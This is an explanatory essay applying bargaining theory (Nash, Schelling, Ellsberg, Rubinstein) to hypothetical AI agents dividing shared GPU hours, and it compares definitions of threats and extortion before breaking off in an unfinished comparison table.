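# Threats, commitments and fair demands in bargaining between AI agents over shared resources

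## The bargaining problem when AI agents share compute

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. Economists have long studied it between buyers and sellers, employers and unions, and trading nations. AI agents (software systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) now face it too, because they often share machines that cannot serve all of them at once.

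Suppose two agents, A and B, work for different owners and share a cluster with 100 hours of GPU time. If they agree on a division, the cluster follows it and they use all 100 hours. If they fail to agree, a crude scheduler gives each agent 20 hours and the other 60 go to waste. Value is linear in hours, so 40 hours are worth twice as much to an agent as 20. Neither agent cares how many hours the other gets.

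Agents may have to divide other things besides compute. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, counts any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources as bargaining. Possible subjects include the allocation of compute among stakeholders, legal settlements and the specification of a jointly trained successor system. On a smaller scale, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, had coding agents negotiate over queue positions and time slots on one shared machine. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025) describes two language-model agents, each acting for one "slice" of a mobile network (a virtual network with its own service requirements), that must agree on how to split bandwidth and processor capacity without exceeding the total of either. Researchers have also begun to run negotiations between agents in large numbers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026),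 a study of supply contracts, reports on 9,840 negotiations run for the study and mentions an international competition with more than 180,000.

### The division without threats

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) sets out the standard description of a bargaining problem, which consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the parties can reach by agreement, and the disagreement point is the pair they get if bargaining fails. In the GPU case, the feasible set contains every pair (x, y) of non-negative hours with x + y ≤ 100, and the disagreement point is (20, 20). An agent's gain from agreement is whatever it receives above its disagreement payoff. Together the gains come to 60 hours, the amount the scheduler would waste if bargaining failed, so the agents are bargaining over those 60 hours.

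How much should each expect to get? The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, approached this by writing down conditions that a reasonable answer should meet:

- The parties do not settle on an outcome if another is available that both would prefer.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same.
- The answer does not depend on the units in which one measures each party's satisfaction.
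- If some options disappear, but the agreed outcome is still available, the parties still agree on it.

Nash then proved that only one rule meets all of these conditions. Under this rule, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains, known as the Nash bargaining solution.

For the two agents the product is (x − 20)(y − 20). Since they use all 100 hours, y = 100 − x, and the product becomes (x − 20)(80 − x). It peaks midway between 20 and 80, at x = 50, so the solution gives each agent 50 hours. The product there is 30 × 30 = 900, compared with 40 × 20 = 800 for a 60–40 split and 50 × 10 = 500 for a 70–30 split. When value is linear, each party receives its disagreement payoff plus half of the total gains, here 20 + 30. Nash likewise concluded that bargainers who can pay each other in money end up with equal profits.

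The product is hardly needed in a case this even. The situation looks the same from A's side as from B's, so the second condition requires equal shares, and the first requires that the shares add up to 100. The other two conditions matter when the parties differ. Nash's proof rescales the payoffs until the point with the largest product has equal coordinates, encloses the feasible set in a larger, symmetrical one, and finds the solution for that larger set. The fourth condition then implies that the same solution holds for the original set.

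That last step is open to dispute. Suppose that B's job can use at most 60 hours. Nash's rule still gives 50 each, because the divisions that have dropped out were ones the agents would not have chosen anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival rule that Baumann describes, replaces the fourth condition and divides the gains in proportion to the most that each party could possibly gain. A could gain at most 60 hours and B now at most 40, so the gains split 36 to 24, and A ends up with 56 hours and B with 44. If B demands 50, it asks for exactly its share by one rule and for six hours too many by the other. A fair demand, in other words, is fair relative to a stated rule. (Maximising the total does not help to choose between the two divisions: with linear value, both add up to 100.)

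Nash's answer also idealises the parties, assuming that they are highly rational, know each other's preferences in full and bargain with equal skill. AI agents may not be equally skilled. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that in Project Deal, a marketplace in which Claude agents traded the personal belongings of employees at the AI company Anthropic, the more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. More importantly, Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the treatment to situations in which threats play a role. The GPU case as described meets the 1950 condition because A cannot take away the 20 hours that B gets from the scheduler, so the division of 50 to 50 is the no-threat baseline for measuring what a threat achieves.

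### An offer and a refusal

Nash's rule selects a division but does not describe how the parties arrive at it. Any division that gives both agents more than 20 hours is better for both than failure, so many divisions are possible. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that there is "no resting place" in such a range, because wherever the parties settle, at least one of them would have taken less rather than walk away, and the other knows it. If B holds out for 50, A can reply that B would accept 45 rather than fall back on 20. A can make the same reply if B then holds out for 45.

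One way to get a definite prediction is to fix the procedure, as in the ultimatum game, which allows one offer and one answer. The proposer names a division, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, both receive what the proposer named. If the responder rejects, the surplus is lost, which leaves both players with nothing in the usual laboratory version and with the scheduler's 20 hours in the GPU case.

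Let A propose, in whole hours, and let B respond. Backward induction solves the game from its last move. Once the offer is on the table, B compares it with 20. An offer of 21 is better than 20, so a B that cares only about its own hours accepts 21 and anything higher. A can work this out in advance. It offers 21 and keeps 79. (At an offer of exactly 20, B is indifferent, and the theory does not settle what it does.)

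Now suppose B announces beforehand that it will reject anything under 50. If A believed this, A would offer 50, because a lower offer would leave A with 20. The strategies "offer 50" and "reject anything under 50" form a Nash equilibrium, since neither agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that every possible division can be supported as an equilibrium in this way. But if A actually offered 30, B would not want to refuse, because it would lose 10 hours by doing so. Game theorists therefore add a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, under which each player's strategy must still be its best course at every point the game might reach. B's announcement fails this test, so A has no reason to believe it. A declared act is credible when the other party believes it because the agent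 would want to carry it out or can no longer avoid it.

Human players do not behave as this calculation predicts. Güth and Kocher report that proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum on average, that responders almost always accept such offers, and that acceptance falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20 per cent. When experimenters auctioned off the two roles, the proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's, and equal splits became rare as offers of about a third took their place. People's sense of a fair share evidently depends on how they came by their position. These results count against the assumption that people care only about their own payoff, but not against the logic of backward induction. If a responder minds being treated unfairly, rejecting a low offer may be the best reply, and in that case the refusal is credible. The credibility of an AI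 agent's refusal likewise depends on how the agent is disposed to respond to a low offer, and its announcements are weak evidence of that.

### How a commitment makes a refusal credible

Schelling argued that a bargainer who cares only about the outcome can make a refusal believable by making it true. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000, but saying so achieves little. Suppose instead that he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by giving up the freedom to concede, which he would otherwise have used.

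Such a step is called a commitment because it binds an agent's later choices. B can make the same kind of commitment as the buyer, using GPU hours instead of dollars. Suppose B signs a contract to forfeit 30 hours of its computing time elsewhere if it accepts fewer than 50 hours here. Accepting 49 hours would then leave B with a net 19, which is less than the 20 it gets from the scheduler. B therefore prefers the scheduler to any offer under 50. A can work this out by the same backward induction as before, so it offers 50.

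The mechanism does not favour an equal division. With a penalty of 59 hours, B could bind itself to refuse anything under 79 hours. A rational A would then accept 21 hours rather than fall back on the scheduler's 20. Commitment gives B the full advantage that the proposer had in the ultimatum game, whether or not B's demand is fair.

On Schelling's account, the tactic works only if the commitment is irrevocable and the other party can see it. Either condition can fail. For example, the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling also imagined two people bargaining by letter, where a signature binds the writer before the other has read it. If both sign, no sale is possible. Similarly, if A and B each commit to accepting no fewer than 60 hours, without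 knowing what the other has done, their demands add up to 120 and the scheduler wastes its 60 hours, which both agents would have preferred to avoid.

Schelling also observed that people can commit themselves by sending someone else to bargain under instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side. An owner can do much the same with an AI agent, provided the other side can check the agent's instructions and knows that nobody will revise them before the deadline.

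### What learning adds

So far A and B have worked out their best moves from a description of the game, but many AI agents instead learn how to act. A learning agent follows a policy, a rule that maps its observations to actions, usually by assigning a probability to each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its policy to collect more reward over time. Baumann describes the common policy-gradient methods, which compute how the expected reward would change with each of the policy's parameters (the weights, in a neural network) and then adjust the parameters slightly to increase it.

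Suppose B's reward is the number of hours it receives, and its starting policy rejects an offer of 30 hours half the time. B gets 20 hours if it rejects the offer and 30 if it accepts, so every update after such an offer makes acceptance a little more likely. After enough games, B nearly always accepts 30 hours, which is the answer backward induction gives, even though B has not reasoned about the game.

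The outcome may differ if A learns too. While B rejects half of all offers of 30, such an offer gets A 70 hours half the time and 20 the other half, an average of 45. If B always accepts an offer of 50, that offer gets A 50, so A's updates push it towards the equal split. Once A has stopped offering 30, B no longer receives the offers that would train it to stop refusing them. Whether B learns to accept low offers before A learns to stop making them depends partly on how fast each agent adapts and which offers come up early on. Each agent's environment changes as the other learns, and Baumann notes that standard single-agent methods can fail for this reason.

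Changes to an agent's weights over many games are easy to confuse with adaptation within one game. If a policy takes the negotiation history as input, an agent can offer 30, be refused and then offer 45 without any change to its weights. An agent that concedes late in a negotiation may therefore be following a policy that was fixed in training. Language-model agents commonly adapt in this way, using the text of the conversation. Some also keep notes, as in the experiment of Kumar and colleagues, where agents use memory and reflection to carry lessons from one task to the next.

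A trained policy can make a threat to reject low offers credible. Backward induction assumes that the responder weighs its options afresh when the offer comes. An agent trained to reject low offers instead rejects them even when accepting would leave it better off, much as if it had signed a contract to do so. The policy affects the proposer, A, as a contract would only if A knows about the policy or has learned of it from earlier refusals.

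### Threats, refusals and coercion

The example illustrates the three questions at the center of the dispute over threats and fair demands. The first is how threats and commitments affect the division. If A could jam the scheduler and cut B's 20 hours to 5, B would have more to lose if bargaining failed, and the argument for 50 each would no longer apply as it stands.

A second question is what counts as a threat. A working definition is a declared or evident readiness to harm the other party unless it complies. Jamming the scheduler seems a clear case. But B may also tell A that it wants 50 hours and will otherwise leave the matter to the scheduler. A would then get 20 hours, which is 30 fewer than under an equal split but the same as it could have had without bargaining. Whether B has threatened A or merely declined an offer depends on the default, the outcome used to judge whether someone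 has been made worse off. The disagreement point is only one candidate for that default.

The third question is whether a fair demand can be coercive. Coercion roughly means getting another party to comply through a threat that wrongs it or leaves it no acceptable alternative. Suppose B has learned in training to reject every offer under 50, and A has learned from many refusals to offer 50. Like an extortionist, B has changed A's behaviour by making lower offers worse for A, but it has obtained only the share that Nash's rule assigns to it.

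## How a threat changes the division: the classical theory

The equal split of 50 hours each assumes that neither agent can reduce the 20 hours the other gets from the scheduler if the talks fail. In the case considered here, an agent can do so by flooding the job queue with worthless jobs instead of waiting for the scheduler. If only A floods the queue, A gets 10 hours and B gets none, so A loses 10 hours compared with waiting and B loses 20. Game theorists disagree about whether this option gets A more than 50 hours in an agreement, mostly because they differ about what a bargainer can commit itself to.

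### Tying one's own hands

Suppose A tells B that it will flood the queue unless B accepts 45 hours. If B refuses, A gains nothing by flooding. It would end up with 10 hours, when it could have 20 from the scheduler or 50 by going back to the equal split. In the essay that became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling took this to be what sets a deterrent threat apart: whoever makes it would gain nothing by acting on it, whether or not the other side has already moved. He contrasted it with a firm's notice that it will cut its price if a competitor does, which only informs the competitor of what the firm would want to do anyway. (Whether both deserve the name "threat" is disputed.)

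A therefore needs a commitment, as the house buyer did, but a conditional one. The buyer commits to never paying more than $16,000. If A committed to flooding the queue whatever B did, B would have no reason to concede. A has to commit to flooding the queue if B refuses and holding off if B accepts. B must believe the promise to hold off as well as the threat.

Schelling concluded, paradoxically, that weakness is often a strength in bargaining. A man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A government can hold a position more firmly if its legislature has fixed that position by law and will not meet again in time to change it. In each case the other side knows that only it can still prevent the bad outcome. Schelling used a term from accident law to describe this, saying that a commitment leaves the other party with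 the "last clear chance".

The threat can be large, because a threat that succeeds does not have to be carried out. Schelling argues that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. It need not hurt the victim more than the threatener. For example, a driver in a new car may get his way by threatening to smash into an old one. A series of small threats may work where a large one would not be believed. A could flood the queue for a few minutes after each refusal, which would do A little harm and give B early evidence that more will follow.

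The content of a demand also affects how firmly a bargainer can commit to it. Schelling doubted that anyone could convincingly refuse to move from a wage of exactly $2.07½, since $2.02¼ would do almost as well. It is easier to commit to a principle that happens to produce that figure, such as profit sharing. By the same reasoning, B should find it easier to commit to "equal shares" than to 53 hours.

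B can defend itself against the threat of a flood mainly before A commits to it. B can bind itself first, become unreachable, or show itself so stubborn that A expects the threat to fail. Once A is committed, stubbornness only brings on the flood. If B has refused, both agents would like to undo A's commitment, because the threat has lost its purpose, but they may fail to agree on how, since different ways of undoing it lead to different divisions. A restricted agenda can also protect B. In Schelling's example, two countries negotiate tariffs on cheese and cars. If one side's representatives have no authority to discuss any other tariff, the other side cannot easily use a third tariff as a threat.

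Schelling's argument rests on examples. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a book on game theory, and that he then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Yet he concedes in his essay that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using such a tactic deliberately. He makes a good case that commitment would help a negotiator who could arrange it, but he regarded the question of who can do so, and how, as mainly empirical.

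### How likely must the threat be?

A victim usually cannot tell whether the threatener is committed. The economist Daniel Ellsberg centred his analysis on this doubt. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture he gave in March 1959, describes a game in which the victim complies or resists and the threatener accepts the result or punishes. If A is the threatener and demands that B settle for 45 hours, B's payoffs are as follows.

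| | A does not flood | A floods |
|---|---|---|
| B resists | 50 | 0 |
| B complies | 45 | ruled out |

The 50 in the first row is based on the assumption that the agents return to the equal split if A's threat turns out to be empty, and the last cell on the assumption that A keeps its promise to hold off.

Let p be B's estimate of the probability that A will flood the queue if B resists. Resisting is then worth 50 × (1 − p) hours on average, and complying is worth 45. B does better to comply when 45 > 50 × (1 − p), that is, when p is above 10 per cent. If A demands that B settle for 20 hours, B does better to comply only when p is above 60 per cent. For an offer of x hours, the threshold is (50 − x)/50, which is the amount B gives up by complying divided by the amount it stands to lose by resisting. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

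A threat thus needs very little credibility when the demand is modest. B should hand over five hours even if it thinks the odds are five to one that A is bluffing. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman retells the case that Ellsberg used in the lecture. In December 1958 a woman passed a New York bank teller a note in which she claimed that the glass in front of him held acid and threatened to throw it in his face unless he filled her bag. He gave her $3,420. Casselman sets the teller's damage at 0 if he resists and nothing happens, 20 if he complies and 100 if she throws the acid, which makes the critical risk one in five. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a teller could think the note was probably a bluff and still be right to pay.

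The threshold depends on the payoffs. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A will break its promise and flood the queue even after B complies. Complying is then worth only 36 hours, and the threshold for the smaller demand rises from 10 to 28 per cent. Suppose instead that B has arranged a backup that would give it 30 hours if A floods the queue. The threshold for the smaller demand then rises from 10 to 25 per cent, and no threat of flooding could make B settle for 20 hours, even if B were certain that A would carry it out.

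Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied the idea to nuclear war. The critical risk in this case is the probability of an American first strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. He argued that placing vulnerable American missiles in Europe would lower the critical risk by making it much worse for the Soviet Union to be struck first, whereas weapons that are hard to destroy, such as missile submarines, would raise it. On this analysis, missiles meant to deter a Soviet attack could make one more tempting. Similarly, an agent that acquires a better means of flooding the queue may give its rival a reason to act first, an option that the blackmail matrix leaves out.

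A also runs a risk. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* compares what a threatener gains if the victim gives in with what it loses if it has to carry out the threat. When A is truly committed and demands 55 hours, it gains 5 hours over the equal split if B gives in and loses 40 if B refuses, because carrying out the threat leaves it with only 10. B would have to give in eight times out of nine for A to break even. Demanding 80 hours would reduce this to four times out of seven, but would raise B's threshold from 10 to 60 per cent. In that paper's numerical example, the threatener stands to gain 1,000 and lose 500, so one success in three is enough. By comparison, flooding the queue is a poor way to extort hours from B, because A loses too much by carrying it out.

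Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible enough. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or be or appear irrational. Schelling's commitments cover the first two. The last two require no binding power, and the game doesn't assume any, because p already includes whatever B believes about A's ability to bind itself.

### Threats that move the disagreement point

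In the blackmail game, A names a figure and B can only accept or refuse it. Nash's 1953 paper deals with parties who can both make threats and then bargain. In the first stage of his model, each agent chooses what it will do if the talks fail, without knowing the other's choice, and is then bound by that choice. In the second stage, the agents know both threats and divide the hours by Nash's rule. Rational agents reach an agreement, so neither carries out its threat, but the threats still affect the division because they determine the disagreement point.

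Call the disagreement payoffs a for A and b for B. Under Nash's rule A again receives its own payoff plus half of the 100 − a − b hours that an agreement gains:

a + (100 − a − b)/2 = (100 + a − b)/2.

B receives (100 + b − a)/2. The formula is this simple only if value is transferable, meaning an hour given up by one agent is worth as much to the other. The four possible pairs of threats lead to these divisions.

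| Threats chosen | Hours if talks fail (A/B) | Hours by agreement (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 20/20 | 50/50 |
| Only A floods | 10/0 | 55/45 |
| Only B floods | 0/10 | 45/55 |
| Both flood | 0/0 | 50/50 |

If only A threatens to flood, its share rises from 50 hours to 55 and B's falls to 45. If B makes the same threat, B gets 50 hours again. Each agent therefore gains five hours by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten and the division returns to 50–50.

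They would have reached the same division if neither could flood the queue, but failed talks would now waste all 100 hours instead of 60. Perfectly rational agents lose nothing from this, because their talks never fail. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the talks failed anyway, each agent could expect 45 hours on average, compared with 47 if neither had threatened.

According to the formula, only the difference between the disagreement payoffs affects the division. A threat that hurts both agents equally therefore achieves nothing, and one that hurts A more than B would reduce A's share. Schelling's driver can still gain by threatening to wreck his new car against an old one, because he has bound himself to a demand as well as to a punishment, and the other driver can only yield or crash. Nash's agents bind themselves only to the punishment and then bargain as equals over the gains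 from avoiding it. If A could also bind itself to a demand, it could ask for 99 hours, and a B that would get nothing by refusing would accept the remaining one. A's ability to flood the queue would then gain it 49 hours instead of 5.

Even the smaller figure assumes that something binds the agents to their threats. Once the talks have failed, A gains nothing by flooding. If B waits, A loses 10 hours by flooding, and if B floods, A gets nothing whether it floods or waits. Without a contract, a program or some other device to bind them, each agent can expect the other to wait, and the disagreement point goes back to 20/20.

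In *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, Joan Esteban and József Sákovics (2008) object to the second stage. They consider two siblings who must divide an inheritance of ten euros. A legal dispute would waste seven euros, leaving two for the stronger sibling and one for the weaker. Nash's rule divides the seven euros equally, so the siblings end up with 5.50 and 4.50. Esteban and Sákovics ask why an advantage in court should disappear when the siblings negotiate. They reason that the siblings will first secure what each would get from a dispute, then face the same prospect over the remaining seven euros, and so on until nothing is left to fight about. The final shares are in the ratio two to one, about 6.67 and 3.33.

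This reasoning can give A all 100 hours if only A makes a threat. Suppose flooding the queue would always leave A with a tenth of the hours still in dispute and B with none. A would then secure 10 hours, then a tenth of the remaining 90, and so on until it had them all. A therefore gets 100 hours rather than 55 only if it can keep renewing its threat over the hours that remain. Nash's model better fits a single threat to flood the queue once, while an agent that could disrupt the cluster at will would be closer to the siblings' case.

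### A fallback that nobody would choose

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining without such commitments. In his model, two parties take turns making offers. The responder can either accept, which ends the game, or refuse and make the next offer. A proposer must honour an offer if the other party accepts it at once, but neither party is bound by what it said in earlier rounds. They have a reason to agree because delay leaves them both worse off.

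Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of the hours by 10 per cent, perhaps because the agents' jobs have deadlines. Let x be the number of hours that a proposer can keep. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round and keep x then, which is worth 0.9x now. The current proposer therefore has to offer 0.9x. The two shares must add up to 100:

x + 0.9x = 100.

The proposer keeps 52.6 hours and the responder gets 47.4. If a round of delay reduces the value of the hours by only 1 per cent, the shares are about 50.3 and 49.7, and they approach equality as that loss shrinks further. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that Nash and Rubinstein thus provide two different justifications for a 50–50 split. Rubinstein's model favours the more patient party. If each round of delay reduced the value of the hours by 5 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, A would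 keep 69 hours when it made the first offer.

Suppose a responder can now leave the talks and take the scheduler's 20 hours instead of making a counter-offer. With 10 per cent lost in each round, B is offered 47.4 hours, so it has no reason to leave. If A could reduce B's 20 hours to zero by flooding the queue, B would still get 47.4 hours. This is the outside-option principle, under which a fallback does not affect the division if nobody would choose it over continuing to bargain.

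A good enough fallback does affect the division, but only by setting a minimum for the agent that has it. If B could get 60 hours elsewhere, A would have to offer it 60 and would keep 40. Nash's formula, with disagreement payoffs of 20 for A and 60 for B, would instead give A 30 hours and B 70, because B would receive its 60 hours plus half of the 20-hour gain from agreeing.

Whether the threat to flood the queue gains A five hours or none depends on how the talks can end. The outside-option principle applies to a fallback that a party has to choose. Suppose instead that delay is free, but each refusal carries a 10 per cent chance that the cluster closes the negotiation and A carries out its threat, leaving A with 10 hours and B with none. B can no longer ignore the flood, because any refusal might bring it on. The same method as before now gives A 57.4 hours if it makes the first offer and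 52.6 if B does. As the chance of closure per round shrinks, both figures approach 55, the share A gets in Nash's model when it alone makes a threat. A still needs a commitment to flood once the talks have closed. Without one, B can expect the usual 20 hours if they close.

In Rasmusen's model, both parties choose simultaneously how tough to be, and greater toughness always increases the risk that the talks collapse. The only equilibrium between similar players is again an equal split, while a more risk-averse player gets a smaller share.

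The exact figures in these models all depend on players calculating without error, and most also depend on players knowing each other's payoffs. Nash's and Rubinstein's players always reach an agreement, so their models show how a threat changes the division but not how often threats will fail. Suppose B has the 30-hour backup described earlier and A does not know about it. A binds itself to flood the queue unless B settles for 20 hours, confident that B will give in. B refuses because 30 hours are better than 20, and A has to carry out a threat that leaves A with 10 hours. Ellsberg's game allows for a victim who is unsure what the threatener will do, but its threshold is only as accurate as the victim's guesses about payoffs and risks. Because those guesses are subjective, Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art that logic cannot fully capture.

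## What counts as a threat: four definitions compared

A's plan to flood the queue looks like a threat and B's refusal to settle for less than 50 hours looks like hard bargaining, but the payoffs alone do not distinguish them. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats between agents, concludes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade. In its example, Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's savings but costs her $500, and she says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If he refuses and she presses it, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. If he pays, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000. Both are better off than if she had pressed the button, just as a buyer and a seller are both better off with a sale than without one.

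To call this extortion, one has to bring in something else, such as the $10,000 that Bob had before Alice mentioned the button. The four definitions below each bring in something different. They can be tried out on four cases:

- **Flooding.** A says it will flood the queue unless it gets 55 hours.
- **Refusal.** A offers a 60–40 split in its own favour. B says it will leave the matter to the scheduler unless it gets 50.
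- **Leaving.** B rents extra GPU time from a provider and has found the same service elsewhere for 5 per cent less. It says it will move unless the provider matches the price.
- **Binding.** Before the talks, A signs a contract that penalises it for accepting fewer than 60 hours, and shows the contract to B.

As before, the scheduler gives each agent 20 hours if the talks fail, but a flood by A leaves A with 10 hours and B with none.

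### Harm to both sides

In textbooks such as Philip Straffin's *Game Theory and Strategy*, Alice threatens Bob if she says she will respond to some action of his with an act that leaves both of them worse off than if she held back. The harm to Bob gives him a reason to comply. The harm to Alice makes the statement a threat instead of a forecast, because Bob would already expect her to do anything that benefited her. If an act would harm Bob but benefit Alice, she can only promise to forgo it, and so lose the benefit, in return for his compliance.

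Flooding fits this definition well because, once B had refused, it would take 10 hours from A and 20 from B. The definition picks out statements that nobody would believe without a commitment, so it suits Schelling's subject. Schiller's *Is that a threat?* gives a milder example: one of four friends at a cinema says he will go home if the others choose *Moonlight* over *La La Land*, though neither he nor the others want him to go.

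B's refusal also fits this definition, because by turning down 40 hours B loses 20 hours and makes A lose 40. Every refusal of an offer that would benefit both sides is a threat in this sense, so the definition does not distinguish extortion from firm negotiation. It also leaves out some of the worst cases. Suppose flooding gave A 25 hours instead of 10, perhaps because it let A's own jobs through first. B would still lose all of its 20 hours, but A's announcement would no longer be a threat, because A would now gain 5 hours by flooding. Similarly, a robber who says he will kill his victim would not be making a threat if he would be safer leaving no witness.

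### Harm relative to a default

Extortion can also be drawn as a game tree. The extorter either leaves things alone, which leads to the default, or makes a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or drops it. Four conditions make this extortion:

1. For the extorter, the victim's surrender is the best outcome.
2. For the victim, surrendering is worse than the default.
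3. For the extorter, carrying out the threat is worse than dropping it, and worse than the default.
4. For the victim, having the threat carried out is worse than the default.

The first three conditions define a threat, and the fourth turns it into extortion. Alice's demand meets all of them if the default is that she and Bob keep their $10,000. Bob ends up $1,000 below the default if he pays and $10,000 below it if she presses the button. Pressing it costs her $500. Bob would have been better off if Alice had been unable to make a credible threat.

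The fourth condition is supposed to leave room for threats that are not extortion. Walking away from trade talks does not count as a threat under this definition, because it fails the second and third conditions, although people often describe trade talks as each side implying that it will walk away if the other declines its offers, which nobody calls extortion. If the default is no trade, a buyer who gives in to the seller's price still prefers the purchase to no purchase, so giving in is not worse than the default. Walking away is not worse than the default for the seller either, since it is the default.

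If the default is instead the deal the two would otherwise have made, a seller who walks away leaves the buyer worse off than the default. A seller who uses the prospect of walking away to get more than that deal then meets all four conditions, so the demand is extortion and not just a threat.

The same problem arises with any threat that meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. The victim ends up below the default if it surrenders, but not if it resists and the extorter carries out the threat, so a rational victim would resist. Any threat that could succeed against a rational victim must therefore be extortion, and walking away from an ordinary trade is a threat only in the looser, textbook sense.

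*Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion more simply, as threatening to make another agent worse off than the default unless the threatener receives resources such as money or time. Carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener too, but it need not, so the definition covers the flood that gives A 25 hours, provided that B's default is the scheduler's 20 hours. The definition also does not require surrendering to be worse than the default.

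### Acts that make sense only if the target yields

A third approach defines a threat by its motive, as an act that makes sense only if the actor expects the target to change its behaviour. A provider that cuts off a customer who has stopped paying saves machine time whether or not the customer then pays, so the cutoff is not a threat. Flooding the queue is a threat, because A gains nothing from it unless B gives in to avoid it.

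The legal scholar Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, developed a related test to explain why American courts void some agreements made under threat of a lawful act but enforce others. A threat is contrived if the threatener would not have carried out the act had it been unable to make the threat. If it would have acted anyway, it has given an uncontrived warning. The threatener's purpose is useful evidence of what it would have done, but is not part of the test.

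Elhauge defends the test by asking what would happen if the law prevented the parties from communicating. If B could not tell its provider about the cheaper offer, B would leave, and the provider would lose a customer it would rather have kept at the lower price. Silencing a warning therefore hurts both sides. But if A could not announce a flood, there would be no flood and B would be better off.

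Elhauge's main example is a 2012 US Supreme Court ruling on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress had threatened to withdraw the states' existing Medicaid funds unless they agreed to expand the programme. The Court struck down that threat but let Congress withhold the new funds from states that refused. In both cases, a state that refused would go without federal money. According to Elhauge, the difference is that Congress preferred the existing programme to none, so it would have withdrawn the old funds only to put pressure on the states, whereas it did not want to pay the new funds without getting the expansion.

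Part of a demand can be contrived even when the rest is not. Elhauge cites an illustration from a standard summary of contract law, in which a supplier has agreed to deliver metal castings at 50 cents each. After the price of metal rises, the supplier refuses to deliver for less than 75 cents, although rivals sell the same castings for 55 cents, with a delay of several months. Refusing to deliver at the old price may be a genuine warning, but insisting on 75 cents looks contrived, since a smaller increase would have been enough. Similarly, B's warning to its provider is genuine for a price cut of 5 per cent, but not for one of 30 per cent.

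The test also works well when an agent binds itself by contract. Suppose A forfeits 40 hours elsewhere if it accepts fewer than 60 here. Accepting 50 would leave it with a net 10, so it now prefers the scheduler's 20, and its refusal no longer harms both sides. Under the textbook definition, the refusal is therefore no longer a threat, even though the contract made it more credible. Elhauge finds the same fault in Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings, which depends on whether the act would be in the threatener's interest just before it speaks. On Elhauge's own test, A's refusal remains contrived because A would not have signed the contract if it could not have used it against B.

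But the test does not work for the kind of bargaining A and B are doing. Either agent would take 21 hours if it could not insist on more, so B's demand for 50 and A's demand for 60 are both contrived. Elhauge concedes that the test is "not helpful" when two parties divide a surplus that neither could get elsewhere, because any division then reflects contrived threats by both sides. He takes this as a reason to enforce whatever they agree to.

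### Demands for more than a fair share

The fourth definition comes from readers of *planecrash*, a long work of online fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a co-author. Some of its characters come from a society that refuses on principle to give in to threats, but they do not regard refusing an unfair offer as a threat. The story does not formally define a threat, and readers have tried to reconstruct a definition. On one reading, a threat is an attempt to get more than well-coordinated rational parties could expect, by making sure that others get less. In the ultimatum game, such parties would average half the sum each, so on this reading a demand for half is not a threat. Other readers favour the motive test.

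Most people would probably see B as standing up for itself when it refuses 40 hours, and A as trying to take advantage when it binds itself to demand 60. This definition can account for that difference because it is based on fairness. In both cases, the agent insists on a minimum and leaves the other with 20 hours if the talks fail, so the demands differ only in size.

One difficulty is that the fair share depends on the disagreement point. Under Nash's rule, A is entitled to 55 hours if the disagreement point is the one that A's flood would produce, so A could claim that its demand for 55 is fair. To reject the claim, B has to insist on a disagreement point without the flood. But then the agents must know which acts are threats before they can work out the fair share, so using fairness to define a threat is circular.

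Even without a flood, fairness rules can disagree. For example, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule produce different splits when B's job cannot use all the hours. An agent that always rejects anything under 50 is therefore making a threat if the true fair share is 49. This is one argument for rejecting slightly unfair offers only some of the time.

The definition also disregards how an agent pursues its share. Suppose B insists on 60 hours and A replies that it will flood the queue unless it gets 50. Under this definition, A is not making a threat because it is asking for no more than half, even though it is prepared to destroy the 20 hours that B would get from the scheduler. But someone can extort fair treatment, and many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would be examples of this, depending on the default.

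### The four cases compared

The table applies the definitions to the four cases. It counts the hours each agent receives before any penalty under A's contract. The column for the default uses the game tree's four conditions.

| Case | Harm to both | Default | Motive | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
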